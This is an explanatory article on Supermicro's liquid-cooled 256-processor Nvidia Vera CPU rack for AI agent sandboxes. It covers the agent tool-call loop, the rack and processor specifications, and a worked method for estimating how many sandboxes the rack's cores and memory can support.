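# Supermicro's 256-processor Nvidia Vera rack for running AI agents

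## What Supermicro announced and why AI agents need processors

The Nvidia Vera CPU Rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet of server processors that runs the software AI agents use as they work. Supermicro (2026), an American server manufacturer, introduced its version on October 22, 2026. It holds 256 of Nvidia's Vera processors, with a total of 22,528 cores and 45,056 threads. Supermicro rates it for up to 22,500 agent sandboxes at once, or about one per core.

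In this context, an agent is an AI model that works in a loop. The model generates an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which generates the next action. The agent's code and commands run in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. The model itself runs on graphics processors in other racks.

Supermicro has offered the rack on request since announcing it, according to Hartware's *Supermicro präsentiert flüssigkeitsgekühltes NVIDIA Vera CPU-Rack mit 256 CPUs für Agentic AI* (2026), which carries most of the release in German. In the same release, Supermicro describes its companion rack of graphics processors, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as already deliverable, and Supermicro (2026) had announced in a separate release on September 23 that those racks were shipping. Offering the CPU rack "on request" commits the company to little, so anyone planning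 around it still needs a delivery date from Supermicro.

### Processors, cores and racks

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that runs operating systems, compilers, databases and most other software. It runs code well even when the code branches often based on recent results. Server CPUs contain many cores, each of which can run its own program. A thread is one stream of instructions, and each Vera core handles two. The rack's 256 processors have 88 cores each, for a total of 22,528 cores and 45,056 threads, according to heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera*. The two threads on a core share most of its circuits, so a second thread usually adds much less performance than a second core would.

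A graphics processing unit (GPU) applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. Large language models run on GPUs because their computation is mostly matrix multiplication. Compiling a program, by contrast, is a long series of small decisions, many of which depend on the previous one, so it would leave most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle.

Data center operators mount servers in racks, standard-width cabinets whose height is measured in rack units ("U") of 1.75 inches (44.45 mm). Supermicro's existing "Twin" servers fit two machines with two processors each into one unit, so 40 units hold 160 processors, according to heise online. The Vera rack is 48 units high, according to an earlier description on Supermicro's website, so its 256 processors average a little over five per unit. Supermicro credits the liquid cooling for that density. The company also offers air-cooled Vera servers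 that are one or two units high.

### One turn of the agent loop

Nvidia illustrates the loop on its developer blog with a very simple task. The agent has to compile and run hello.c, a short C program.

The turn begins on the GPU, where the model generates a statement that it should compile and run the file. It then generates a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that other software can recognize and act on. The tool call contains the command `gcc -o hello hello.c ; ./hello`. The first half runs gcc, a compiler that translates the source code into an executable program, and the second half runs that program.

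So far the model has only produced text, because a language model cannot execute commands itself. The software around the model passes the tool call to a sandbox, where a CPU runs the compiler and then the new program. The program prints "Hello, world!" and returns a code of 0, which by convention means that it finished without an error. The surrounding software adds the output and the return code to the model's input, and the GPU generates the next piece of reasoning, in this case a remark that the attempt seems to have worked. If the compiler had rejected the file, its error message would have been added to the input in the same way, and the model would probably have corrected the code next.

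Working agents repeat this turn many times, usually with heavier commands that run test suites, search documents, query databases and process the results. Supermicro also describes physical simulations, in which an agent sets up a run, a CPU computes the physics step by step, and the output is used in the next call to the model. CPUs also handle orchestration, which means scheduling when and where each agent's tasks run.

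Nobody checks an agent's commands before they run, and a model may generate one that deletes the wrong directory or fills the disk. A sandbox with its own files and limits protects other agents and the host machine from that damage. It also gives each task a clean start. Two agents repairing the same program, for example, need separate copies so that neither runs into the other's half-finished changes. An operator running thousands of agents therefore needs thousands of sandboxes, each using memory and processor time.

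### What a slow tool call holds up

Agents need CPUs in two settings. One is when a company serves an agent to users. The output of each tool call becomes part of the model's next input, and this repeats until the task is done. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, stay fixed throughout.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the scores are used to update the model's weights. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model works on it in a sandbox over a series of turns, as it would for a user, and the sandbox then runs tests on the result. If the repaired program passes, the attempt earns a high score, and the training software adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Developers commonly run several attempts at each task in parallel to compare better attempts with worse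 ones. For example, a training batch of 512 tasks with 16 attempts each would need 8,192 sandboxes, all busy at roughly the same time. Serving produces a different pattern of load because users arrive and leave when they like.

For a user, slow tool calls mean delay, and the delay adds up because the agent usually needs the result of one step before it can take the next. If an agent makes 40 tool calls of three seconds each, the user waits two minutes for tools alone. If the model needs another two minutes to generate its text, the task takes four minutes, and CPUs twice as fast would cut that to three. The saving shrinks quickly if tools account for less of the total. With 20 seconds of tool time, doubling CPU speed would save ten seconds. The saving also shrinks when a tool spends its time waiting for a website or a remote database, because a faster CPU does not shorten that wait.

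Nvidia argues that slow CPUs also leave GPUs waiting, and idle GPUs are more expensive than idle CPUs. The argument is strongest for RL. In the simplest form of RL, the model's weights cannot be updated until every attempt in a batch has finished, so a few sandboxes running long compilations can hold up every GPU assigned to the job. Developers can reduce the delay by starting new attempts before the old ones end, but the model then trains partly on attempts from a slightly outdated version of itself. When GPUs are serving users, they can process other people's requests while one agent's command runs. A single slow call then delays one user and wastes little GPU capacity, apart from the memory that the interrupted conversation may continue to occupy. Idle GPUs become a serious problem in serving only when tool calls are generally slow or there are too few CPUs to keep enough agents running.

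Nvidia sells both kinds of chip and has an obvious interest in persuading GPU customers that they need more CPUs. But the mechanism is real, and it would work the same way with Intel or AMD processors. Nvidia's case for Vera in particular depends on its claim about the kind of CPU agents need. The company argues that for the past decade, manufacturers designed data center CPUs for cloud rental, which favors many cores at a low cost per core, while the speed of individual cores improved more slowly. Extra cores let more agents run at once, but they do little for a single agent whose steps must run in sequence, unless a step can be split across several cores, as a large compilation often can. An operator running many background agents that don't need to finish quickly could reasonably choose a different processor from one who wants quick answers for users.

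### The rack that runs the models

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is Nvidia's rack for training and running the models themselves. It contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the same type of CPU as in the new rack. The CPUs connect to the GPUs over a direct link that Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) puts at 1.8 terabytes per second. They have 3,168 cores in total, or 44 per GPU. Those cores have to keep the GPUs supplied with data and work, which limits the capacity left for sandboxes. The new rack has about seven times as many CPUs and no GPUs to supply.

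Supermicro's release, as carried by Hartware, describes GPUs as the main engine for generating text, code and queries, while sandboxes on CPUs execute the actions and evaluate the results. Supermicro reasons that a data center with hundreds or thousands of GPUs will need dedicated CPUs to host thousands or even millions of these sandboxes. Nvidia makes the same case for reinforcement learning in its Vera Rubin platform announcement, which presents the CPU rack as the place to test and validate what the GPU systems produce. Neither argument establishes a ratio of CPU racks to GPU racks, which depends on how many agents an operator runs at once and how much of their time those agents spend executing commands.

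The CPU rack can also be used on its own. Supermicro suggests it for databases, data analysis and large software builds, and for the schedulers Slurm and Kubernetes, which distribute jobs across a cluster of machines. Its earlier web page also promoted the rack for scientific simulation. All this is ordinary server work, so a buyer whose plans for agents change could use the rack for it instead, as long as the software runs on Vera's Arm-compatible cores.

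### From Nvidia's design to Supermicro's product

The 256-processor rack originated with Nvidia. On March 16, 2026, Nvidia (2026) launched the Vera CPU and named Supermicro as a manufacturing partner, along with Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others. That day, Supermicro issued a release promising cooling and other infrastructure for the coming Vera machines. At its GTC conference that month, Nvidia also presented the liquid-cooled rack, planned for the second half of the year. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces full production for Vera CPU shipping later this year* included two of the figures that Supermicro used in October, the 256 processors and a capacity of about 22,500 environments.

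On June 1, Supermicro (2026) followed with standard plans for whole data centers of NVL72 racks, in blocks of 1,152 GPUs, or 16 racks. By late July, its website described its own 256-processor Vera rack, with the same core and thread counts as the October product. The October release therefore changed little in the basic hardware specification. It offered to take requests and described a choice of power supplies, support for Nvidia's software for monitoring agents, and an optional layout that combines CPU racks with NVL72 racks.

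The rack was described as supporting "more than 22,500" concurrent environments in March and July, and "up to 22,500" sandboxes in October. The figure changed from a minimum to a maximum while the number of processors stayed the same, which is a reason to treat it as a round rating rather than a measured limit.

Nvidia designed most of the rack's computing and networking hardware, including the Vera processor and its cores, the BlueField-4 data processing units (separate processors that handle networking and security) and the Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment that connects the machines. The rack follows the third generation of MGX, Nvidia's modular reference design, which manufacturers use to build their own servers and racks. The name also comes from Nvidia, whose product page for the "Vera CPU Rack" describes up to 256 processors on MGX.

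Supermicro builds and tests the rack and supplies much of the equipment around it. Its second-generation liquid cooling equipment, DLC-2, includes the metal plates that draw heat from the chips, the units that pump coolant through the racks, and the cooling towers outside. The company sells this equipment as part of Data Center Building Block Solutions (DCBBS), a wider catalogue of data center components and services that also covers power distribution and networking. A single Supermicro team surveys the site, plans the installation, integrates and tests the racks, installs them and supports them afterwards. Because the CPU rack and the NVL72 share the MGX base, a customer can plan both around the same infrastructure.

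Because of this division, another company's rack with the same 256 Vera processors, memory and power settings should execute an agent's commands at about the same speed, as long as its cooling is adequate. Supermicro therefore has to compete for buyers on its cooling and power equipment, price, delivery date, and the quality of its installation and support.

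## Reading the specification of the rack and its processor

Nvidia designed the processor and the rack, so most of the detail behind Supermicro's headline figures comes from Nvidia's documents. Nearly all the rack's totals are one processor's figures multiplied by 256. Nvidia labels its specification table preliminary and warns that every value is an upper limit that may change.

### Where 22,500 sandboxes comes from

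The sandbox rating is the rack's core count, 22,528, rounded down, which allows one sandbox per core. Nvidia describes agent environments on its product page as "often mapped to dedicated CPU cores", and likewise describes a single core running each lightly threaded task from start to finish in a March blog post on the Vera processor.

The rating is therefore the number of sandboxes the rack holds if each one is allocated its own core. The total is higher if an operator puts several mostly idle sandboxes on one core, and lower if a sandbox that compiles large programs gets four cores.

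Nvidia's "more than 22,500" and Supermicro's "up to 22,500" both fit a rack with 22,528 cores, but the margin is only 28 cores. Supermicro's wording is safer for planning because the processors sit in 128 separate servers, each with its own operating system. Reserving just one core per server for the operating system and the software that manages the sandboxes would leave 22,400. Nvidia's design reduces the need for this reserve, since separate processors on the network cards take over some of the management work and each core has a second thread for background tasks.

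Neither company has published a test of a full rack running that many sandboxes. Nvidia's sandbox comparisons run on a single processor, so they can show how 88 busy cores affect one another, but not what happens when 128 servers start thousands of sandboxes at once and fetch their files over the same network.

In the March post, Nvidia also claims more than four times the sandbox capacity of a rack of x86 servers, which use Intel or AMD processors. At one sandbox per core, the comparison rack would have fewer than about 5,600 cores, which is low. A 160-processor rack of Supermicro's Twin servers would reach that total with 35 cores per processor, and the largest x86 processors have well over 100. heise online notes that AMD and Intel offer more cores per rack than Nvidia. The fourfold advantage is more plausible against air-cooled machines. Supermicro fits up to 64 Vera processors in an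 air-cooled rack of the same height, or 5,632 cores, exactly a quarter of the number in the liquid-cooled version.

### Each sandbox's share

Dividing the rack's resources by 22,500 gives a more useful picture than the totals do.

| Resource | Per processor | Whole rack | Per sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 88 | 22,528 | 1 |
| Threads | 176 | 45,056 | 2 |
| Memory, maximum | 1.5 TB | 384 TB (marketed as 400 TB) | about 17 GB |
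| Memory, recommended | about 0.78 TB | 200 TB | about 9 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 300 TB/s | about 13 GB/s |
| Shared cache | 164 MB | 42 GB | about 1.9 MB |

The advertised 400 TB of memory is rounded up. At 1.5 TB per processor, the total is 384 TB. If 1.5 TB means 1,536 GB, as is common with memory sizes, the total is 393 TB, and each sandbox still gets about 17 GB.

In a footnote to its table, Nvidia recommends 200 TB of memory, about half the maximum, which gives each core about 9 GB. Supermicro advertises the 400 TB maximum on its web page for the rack and leaves out the recommendation. Of two racks with the same name and core count, one could have twice as much memory as the other, so a buyer comparing quotations should check how much each one includes.

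These shares are averages, and the rack's memory does not form a single pool. A sandbox normally uses the memory of the server it runs on. In the recommended configuration, a server with two processors has about 1.56 TB for 176 sandboxes. If 20 of them grow to 40 GB each, they take 800 GB and leave the other 156 with less than 5 GB each, even if another server in the rack has unused memory. The operating system also needs some of the memory.

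Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read and write its memory. Dividing 1.2 TB/s by 88 cores gives 13.6 GB/s per core, which Nvidia rounds up to 14. The rack's marketed total of 300 TB/s is rounded down from 307, so dividing it among the rack's cores gives a slightly lower 13.3 GB/s each. Nvidia states that the processor sustains over 90% of its peak bandwidth under load, which would leave a little more than 12 GB/s per core.

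One core can use more than that when the other cores are mostly idle, up to 80 GB/s according to the technology site TechSpot. A command that reads through a large dataset could therefore have about six times as much bandwidth on a nearly empty processor as on a full one. This qualifies the promise in Nvidia's launch text, carried by the trade publication StorageNewsletter (2026), that the environments would each run "independently at full performance". A sandbox with its own core does not have to wait for processor time, but it still competes with the others for memory bandwidth, shared cache and the network.

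### Trays, switches and cables

The processors sit in trays one rack unit high. Each tray holds up to four servers with two processors each, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Vera CPU in Detail*. A full rack therefore needs 32 trays for its 128 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* describes the trays as holding little besides processors and memory modules. ServeTheHome also reports that HPE plans a denser cabinet with up to 640 Vera processors.

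*Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the layout under the name "Vera ETL256". Four switch trays sit in the middle of the rack, with 16 compute trays above them and 16 below. Each tray is one unit high, so together they fill 36 of the 48 units and leave 12 for power shelves and other equipment. Supermicro's descriptions of its own rack do not cover individual trays, but the height, processor count and MGX base match those of the ETL256.

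ETL is Nvidia's label for a new type of MGX rack. The existing type, NVL, connects GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link. In a post on the Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia says ETL racks use either Ethernet or direct links between chips, and that the CPU rack uses Ethernet. ETL and NVL racks share their frames, trays, coolant pipes, power shelves and many smaller parts.

The trays connect at the back to a "spine" of copper cables. Nvidia's suppliers assemble these cables into up to four cartridges and test them in advance, so technicians don't have to wire the trays one by one. The switches contain Nvidia's Spectrum-6 chip. Their rear ports connect to the spine, and 32 sockets on the front take optical modules for links to other racks.

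The cables also help explain the rack's density. At these speeds copper works only over short distances, but it does not need transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. Packing all 256 processors into one cabinet keeps them close enough to connect with copper, and putting the switches in the middle shortens the longest cables. A less dense design would spread the processors over several racks and need more optical links. Patel and colleagues judge that the saving on transceivers more than pays for the added cost of liquid cooling.

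Nvidia spreads the rack's network connections across the four switches in lanes of 200 gigabits per second. Any server can reach any other through a single switch, so traffic inside the rack does not need a second layer of switches. If one switch fails, the other three should still connect the servers, at reduced capacity.

Because the servers are connected by Ethernet, the CPU rack is, to an operator, a cluster of 128 ordinary servers with a fast network. NVLink makes the 72 GPUs of an NVL72 work together as one large accelerator, but nothing similar joins the 256 CPUs. ServeTheHome points out that Vera's only NVLink connection is NVLink-C2C, a short-range version that links adjacent chips. This arrangement suits sandboxes, which rarely need to exchange data, but it would limit a database that needed more memory than one server has.

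### Network cards

The BlueField-4 data processing units (DPUs) are network cards with their own processor cores, which are based on Grace, Nvidia's previous server processor. They take work off the Vera cores, leaving more capacity for sandboxes, and can also run software that monitors agents.

It is less clear how many of these cards come with the rack. Nvidia's product page lists 64 connections that support them, or one card for every four processors and two per tray. Each card would then serve about 350 sandboxes. But Nvidia's March post describes every Vera processor as connected to BlueField-4 cards, which is consistent with 64 only if processors share cards. The product page entry also looks unfinished, with "Xx" where the generation of the connection should be. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet gives no number and lists the company's simpler ConnectX-9 card, or any other compatible card,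 as alternatives. A buyer who wants the DPU's security functions should have the number of cards written into the order.

### Storage and network capacity

Nvidia's product page and datasheet do not list local storage, and Supermicro's material does not specify it either. Every sandbox needs files, including an operating system image, installed packages and often a copy of the program the agent is working on. If each sandbox needed 10 GB of disk space, 22,500 of them would need 225 TB. Sandboxes made from the same image can share many of those files, which would lower the total, but each agent's changes would still need storage.

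One possibility is to fit drives in the trays. Each processor has 88 lanes of PCIe, the standard link for drives and network cards, which is plenty. Space is more likely to be the obstacle, since a tray less than two inches high already has to hold eight processors with their memory and cooling. Operators could instead keep the files on storage servers elsewhere and read them over the network. They can also keep temporary files in memory, which is fast but takes space from the sandbox's 9 GB. Nvidia sells a storage rack in the same family, the BlueField-4 STX, but describes it mainly as a place for the working memory of AI models.

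If files come over the network, loading time depends on its bandwidth, and neither company states how much each server gets. If the rack has 64 network cards, each with one 200-gigabit lane to each of the four switches, every sandbox would get roughly 2.3 gigabits per second when all of them are transferring data. Fetching 2 GB of files would then take about seven seconds, provided the storage servers could keep up. Fetching would be faster in ordinary use because sandboxes would start at different times, but the seven-second estimate is more realistic for reinforcement learning, where thousands of attempts may start together.

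### How a Vera core runs an agent's code

Vera's cores, called Olympus, are the first data center cores that Nvidia has designed entirely itself. The fullest account of them is in Nvidia's July white paper, whose text appears in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*. Nvidia built the core for software that makes many small decisions and often waits for data, such as compilers and Python interpreters.

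A core runs through billions of cycles per second. It fetches instructions from memory, decodes them into internal operations and sends those to the circuits that carry them out. It fetches new instructions while it is still executing older ones.

Branches disturb this flow. A branch is a point in a program where a result determines which instruction runs next, and that result is often not ready when the core has to fetch the instruction. The core therefore predicts the outcome and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards that work and starts again from the branch. A Python interpreter branches constantly because it has to select the code that performs each step of a script. Olympus combines several kinds of predictor, including a neural one that picks up patterns over longer stretches of a program than conventional methods can. Olympus can follow two taken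 branches (those that jump to another part of the program) per cycle.

The core then fetches up to 16 instructions at a time into a queue with room for 48, according to ServeTheHome, and decodes up to ten per cycle. This is what Nvidia means by a "10-wide" core. The width is meant to help each sandbox finish its current command sooner, but real programs seldom reach ten instructions per cycle because many instructions have to wait for earlier ones. Speed also depends on the clock rate, which Nvidia's datasheet leaves out, and on how much work each instruction does, which differs between Arm and x86.

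Waiting for data is a particular problem in Python, where a variable usually refers to an object stored elsewhere in memory. Even adding two numbers means following references before the arithmetic can start. While one instruction waits for its data, Olympus, like other server processors, runs later instructions that do not depend on it. Olympus can also predict a value that has not arrived yet, continue with the prediction and check it afterwards. This prediction works best when a program repeats the same steps with similar data, as loops in scripts often do.

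The operations finally reach the execution circuits. Each core has ten units for whole-number arithmetic and logic, two of which handle slower operations such as multiplication and division. Four more units resolve branches. Six vector units apply one operation to several numbers at once. An agent's commands use these mainly for compression, encryption and data analysis.

Each core also has small, fast memories called caches, which hold recently used instructions and data. The first level has 64 KB for instructions and 96 KB for data, and the second level has 2 MB. The core tries to fetch data into these caches before the program needs it. This is easy when a program reads a list in order, but hard when it uses a number from one list as a position in another, because the second address is unknown until the first lookup finishes. Olympus has a "graph prefetcher" for this pattern. Once it detects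 the relationship between the two lists, it reads ahead in the first and fetches the matching entries from the second.

Nvidia expects this to help agents that search document indexes or trace how the parts of a program depend on one another.

### Two threads on one core

While a sandbox runs an agent's command, it usually also has to write logs, handle network traffic and respond to timers. Each Vera core can run two threads, so the second can do this background work alongside the command. With only one thread per core, the work would interrupt the command or have to move to another core.

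That helps explain why Nvidia counts sandboxes by core rather than by thread. An operator could run one sandbox per thread, about 45,000 in total, but each would have half a core and, in the recommended memory configuration, about 4.4 GB.

Vera uses what Nvidia calls Spatial Multithreading, which divides a core's main resources between its two threads so that a burst of activity on one slows the other less. This should make the time a command takes more predictable, which matters in reinforcement learning because an attempt that finishes too late may not count toward the model's next update.

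When a core's resources are partitioned, a busy thread cannot use those set aside for a quiet one, so Nvidia lets operators choose at runtime between one faster thread and two that are more isolated from each other. Intel and AMD also divide some of a core's internal structures between threads, so Nvidia's approach differs from theirs only in degree, although the company contrasts it with traditional designs in which threads share everything.

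### One die for all 88 cores

Many server processors spread their cores over several pieces of silicon, or dies, because small dies are easier to manufacture. Data then takes longer to reach a core on another die than one on the same die. Vera has all 88 cores on a single die, along with 164 MB of third-level cache that they share. An on-chip network with a bandwidth of 3.4 TB/s connects them.

This design is meant to let sandboxes run equally well on any core. A command should take about as long on one core as on another, and the software that assigns sandboxes to cores does not have to consider which cores are close to which data. Nvidia calls the chip "monolithic", but the term applies only to the part that computes. The circuits that connect to memory and other devices are on separate small dies, and ServeTheHome describes Vera as Nvidia's first processor split up this way.

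The uniformity also applies only within a single chip. Each server has two processors, and a core that needs data from the other processor's memory has to fetch it over the link between them. The link carries 1.8 TB/s but still adds delay. A sandbox with one core can avoid this delay if the operating system keeps the sandbox's memory on the same processor as its core, so operators should check that their software does this.

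Vera's shared third-level cache is fairly small. Tom's Hardware notes that the largest Intel and AMD server processors have significantly more, and that Vera's second-level caches are larger in total, at 176 MB. When 88 sandboxes run unrelated programs, each has on average 2 MB of private cache and a little under 2 MB of the shared cache. A sandbox that works through a lot of data can also push other sandboxes' data out of the shared cache. Programs that outgrow the caches depend on the speed of main memory.

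### Low-power memory

Vera uses LPDDR5X, memory developed for phones and laptops, while most servers use DDR5. Eight controllers connect it to the processor, each moving 16 bytes per transfer. At the top speed of 9,600 million transfers per second, the total bandwidth is 1.23 TB/s, which Nvidia gives as 1.2. LPDDR5X also draws less power than DDR5, which helps in a cabinet this dense.

The high bandwidth is meant for periods when every core is busy. In a rented cloud server, many cores are idle and the active ones can use the spare bandwidth. In a May post on agent workloads, Nvidia argues that agents keep the whole processor loaded, so the bandwidth available to each core under full load matters more than the peak for one core. This argument holds for sandboxes that search documents or process large tables, but bandwidth matters less for small scripts whose data fits in the caches. If an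 operator's sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model to generate its next step, few cores will be busy at once and each active core will have well over 13 GB/s.

LPDDR memory is usually soldered to the circuit board, but Vera's comes on small detachable modules called SOCAMM, so technicians can replace a faulty module without discarding the board. An operator who starts with the recommended 200 TB could also increase the memory later, but would have to replace the existing modules if they already fill every socket.

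## Estimating how much processor and memory agent sandboxes need

Supermicro rates the rack at one core per sandbox, but few sandboxes keep a core busy. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, when its sandbox needs almost no processor time. Operators can therefore overcommit a machine, which means placing more sandboxes on it than it could serve if all were busy at once.

Memory is harder to share than processor cores because a waiting sandbox frees its core immediately but keeps its running programs and unfinished work in memory until the agent continues. Published workloads differ so much in their processor and memory needs that estimates for one Vera rack range from about 5,600 sandboxes to more than 200,000.

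### From creation to teardown

A sandbox starts from an image, the package that holds its files. The host machine fetches the image and starts a container or a small virtual machine from it. These steps strain storage and the network more than the processor. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding tasks whose images averaged 3.5 GB and reached 17.3 GB.

Programs read little of that data. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that runs sandboxes for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The sampled containers read 4% to 13% of their images, depending on the programming language, so DSec fetches each part only when a program reads it.

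Next, a setup script or the agent itself installs the software that the task needs. Installation decompresses archives, compiles code and writes many small files, so it uses the processor and disk heavily at the same time. Modal, which rents out sandboxes, reports that a workload's CPU use can reach ten times its baseline during installation, according to EconoTimes' *Modal's Vera Benchmark Leaves Live Agent Performance Untested*. Memory can also run out at this stage. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a benchmark task in which some models began by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under tight memory limits, the sandbox failed before the agent had written any of its solution.

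The agent then runs commands in short bursts and waits for the model after each burst. During these waits, the sandbox mainly holds memory. In training and evaluation, a final round of tests briefly raises CPU demand again. Teardown takes few resources, but the host has to detect that an agent has finished or failed. DSec stops each sandbox at its time limit so that abandoned ones do not hold memory indefinitely.

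Agent sandboxes run longer than a typical short cloud job. Huang and colleagues found median lifetimes of 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for small virtual machines, and about one sandbox in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

### Measured CPU and memory use

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software engineering tasks and sampled each container's CPU and memory use every second. They recorded 144 runs on a 24-core Intel machine with 128 GB of memory and set no resource limits. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet in 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU in the other 111.

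On average, the containers used 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. The model accounted for 40–45% of the total time and tools for 13–24%. Starting the container and the agent took the rest, mostly because the container software had to adjust file ownership in those large images. Startup could take a much smaller share of the time on another system.

Memory use was usually low but peaked sharply. The agent software needed about 185 MB. Test runs and installations pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme case, a container that averaged 264 MB peaked at 4,060 MB. Reserving 2 to 4 GB for every container would have limited the machine to between 32 and 64 containers. Even 64 would have used less than 36% of its CPU capacity, so for these agents, memory would run out long before processor time.

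Past runs of a task were a poor guide to the next one. When Zheng and colleagues repeated one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent produced a different solution each time. Nvidia found similar variety in records of 163,594 agent sessions, over 97% of which had a unique sequence of steps. Nvidia concludes that operators should buy one balanced type of processor for all sessions. To calculate how much capacity they need, operators can use the average demand across the hundreds of unrelated sandboxes on one processor, which is much steadier than the demand of a single sandbox they cannot predict well.

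DeepSeek's production figures show similarly low CPU use to what Zheng and colleagues found, but at a far larger scale. About 90% of its sandboxes averaged no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they requested. For a sandbox that requests four cores, that is at most a fifth of one core.

One unit of DeepSeek's DSec has about 160 servers with 30,000 cores and 250 TB of memory, and has held about 380,000 sandboxes at peak. That is between 12 and 13 sandboxes per core and roughly 0.66 GB of memory per sandbox. The unit has 8.3 GB of memory per core, close to the 8.9 GB of a Vera rack in Nvidia's recommended configuration. With as many sandboxes per core as DSec at its peak, the Vera rack would hold about 280,000, more than 12 times its rating.

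Few buyers should plan on that number, because DeepSeek wrote its own software to share and reclaim memory and runs many light tasks. It also sends some sandboxes to rented cloud machines at busy times, so the 160 servers may not have handled the whole peak load.

Other agents use the CPU much more heavily. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel processor and a mid-range GPU, and the other had a 72-core Grace, the predecessor of Vera, and a faster H200 GPU. On the Intel machine, searching a 115 GB document collection took 81–83% of an agent's total time. By contrast, an agent that sent its calculations to a remote service spent 88% of its time on the model. Some of the researchers work at Intel, which has an interest in CPU demand.

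For the coding agent, commands took 25–38% of the time on the Intel machine and up to 65% on the one with the faster GPU. When the model runs faster, the sandbox spends less time waiting for it but just as long running commands, so it is busy for a larger share of the time. An operator who measures agents on old GPUs and then installs Rubin GPUs should therefore expect each CPU rack to hold fewer agents than those measurements suggest.

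### The sizing calculation

The duty cycle is the share of its lifetime during which a sandbox is using a core. With that and the memory each sandbox needs, the capacity of a rack is the smaller of two numbers:

- cores × target utilization ÷ duty cycle
- memory ÷ memory per sandbox

Linux records the processor time each container uses, so operators can measure the duty cycle directly. A command that runs on four cores for one second counts as four seconds of processor time. A sandbox that lives for 15 minutes and uses 90 seconds of processor time has a duty cycle of 10%. For a mixed load, the duty cycle is the total processor time of all sandboxes divided by their total lifetime. Averaging the individual percentages would give a two-minute sandbox the same weight as a three-hour one.

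The target utilization leaves spare capacity for times when more sandboxes than usual are busy. At 100%, average demand would fill every core, and any increase would leave some sandboxes waiting.

With a duty cycle of 25% and a target utilization of 75%, the rack's 22,528 cores support 22,528 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 67,584 sandboxes, or 264 per processor. On average, 66 sandboxes per processor are busy. If each becomes busy independently of the others, that number has a standard deviation of √(264 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 7. Each processor has 88 cores, which is 22 more than the average number of busy sandboxes, or roughly three standard deviations.

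A given processor would run short of cores about 0.1% of the time. With 256 processors in the rack, at least one would be short about a fifth of the time, though usually by only a few cores, and the second thread on each core would handle some of the extra work. Letting sandboxes move between the two processors in a server would widen the margin to more than four standard deviations, because the total demand of a larger group varies less relative to its size. However, access to memory on the other processor is slower.

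At 4 GB per sandbox, the recommended 200 TB of memory holds only 50,000 sandboxes, so memory is the limit. The cores would be about 55% busy. Running all 67,584 sandboxes would take 270 TB, which fits within the rack's maximum of 384 TB. An operator with this workload could reasonably pay for more than the recommended memory, since otherwise many of the cores would be idle.

The table repeats the calculation for other duty cycles. The last column shows how much memory each sandbox can have before 200 TB becomes the limit.

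| Duty cycle | Sandboxes the cores support at 75% utilization | Memory available to each from 200 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 337,920 | 0.6 GB |
| 10% | 168,960 | 1.2 GB |
| 25% | 67,584 | 3.0 GB |
| 40% | 42,240 | 4.7 GB |
| 75% | 22,528 | 8.9 GB |

At a duty cycle of 75%, the result is one sandbox per core, which matches Supermicro's rating. Coding agents like those Zheng and colleagues studied are closer to the 10% row, where memory becomes the limit if each sandbox needs more than 1.2 GB.

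### How much memory to allow

Memory per sandbox is the harder number to choose, because peak use is far above the average. Reserving enough for the peak is safe, but Zheng and colleagues estimate that it leaves over 90% of the memory unused, since the peak occurs less than 2% of the time. Suppose a Vera server holds 390 sandboxes that each normally use 0.25 GB and need 4 GB for 2% of the time. About eight would be at their peak at any moment. Even with 20 at their peak, the sandboxes would use about 170 GB of the server's 1,560 GB.

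Overcommitting memory can have much worse consequences than overcommitting processor time. Commands slow down when a server runs out of cores, but if it runs out of memory, the operating system kills programs, and an agent can lose everything it has done so far.

Anthropic measured the effect with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents solve through the command line. It ran the same Claude model under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed any container that exceeded the task's recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced these failures to 2.1%, and removing the limit reduced them to 0.5%. The share of tasks solved was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. Part of that gain came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such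 as installing large packages.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a separate, higher limit at which the system kills the container. Modal's sandboxes can also temporarily use more than the customer requested, and Modal charges for the request or the actual use, whichever is greater. On a Vera rack, an operator could guarantee each sandbox 2 GB, allow peaks of 6 GB and keep a quarter of the 200 TB free for those peaks. The remaining 150 TB would cover the guarantees for 75,000 sandboxes, so the cores would again be the limit in the worked example.

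Software can also reduce the memory that idle sandboxes use. In a test by Huang and colleagues, having small virtual machines share one copy of common files, instead of each caching its own, cut the host's peak memory use by 40%. A more aggressive approach moves a waiting sandbox's memory to disk and restores it before the next command, but this needs fast local drives, which the rack may not include.

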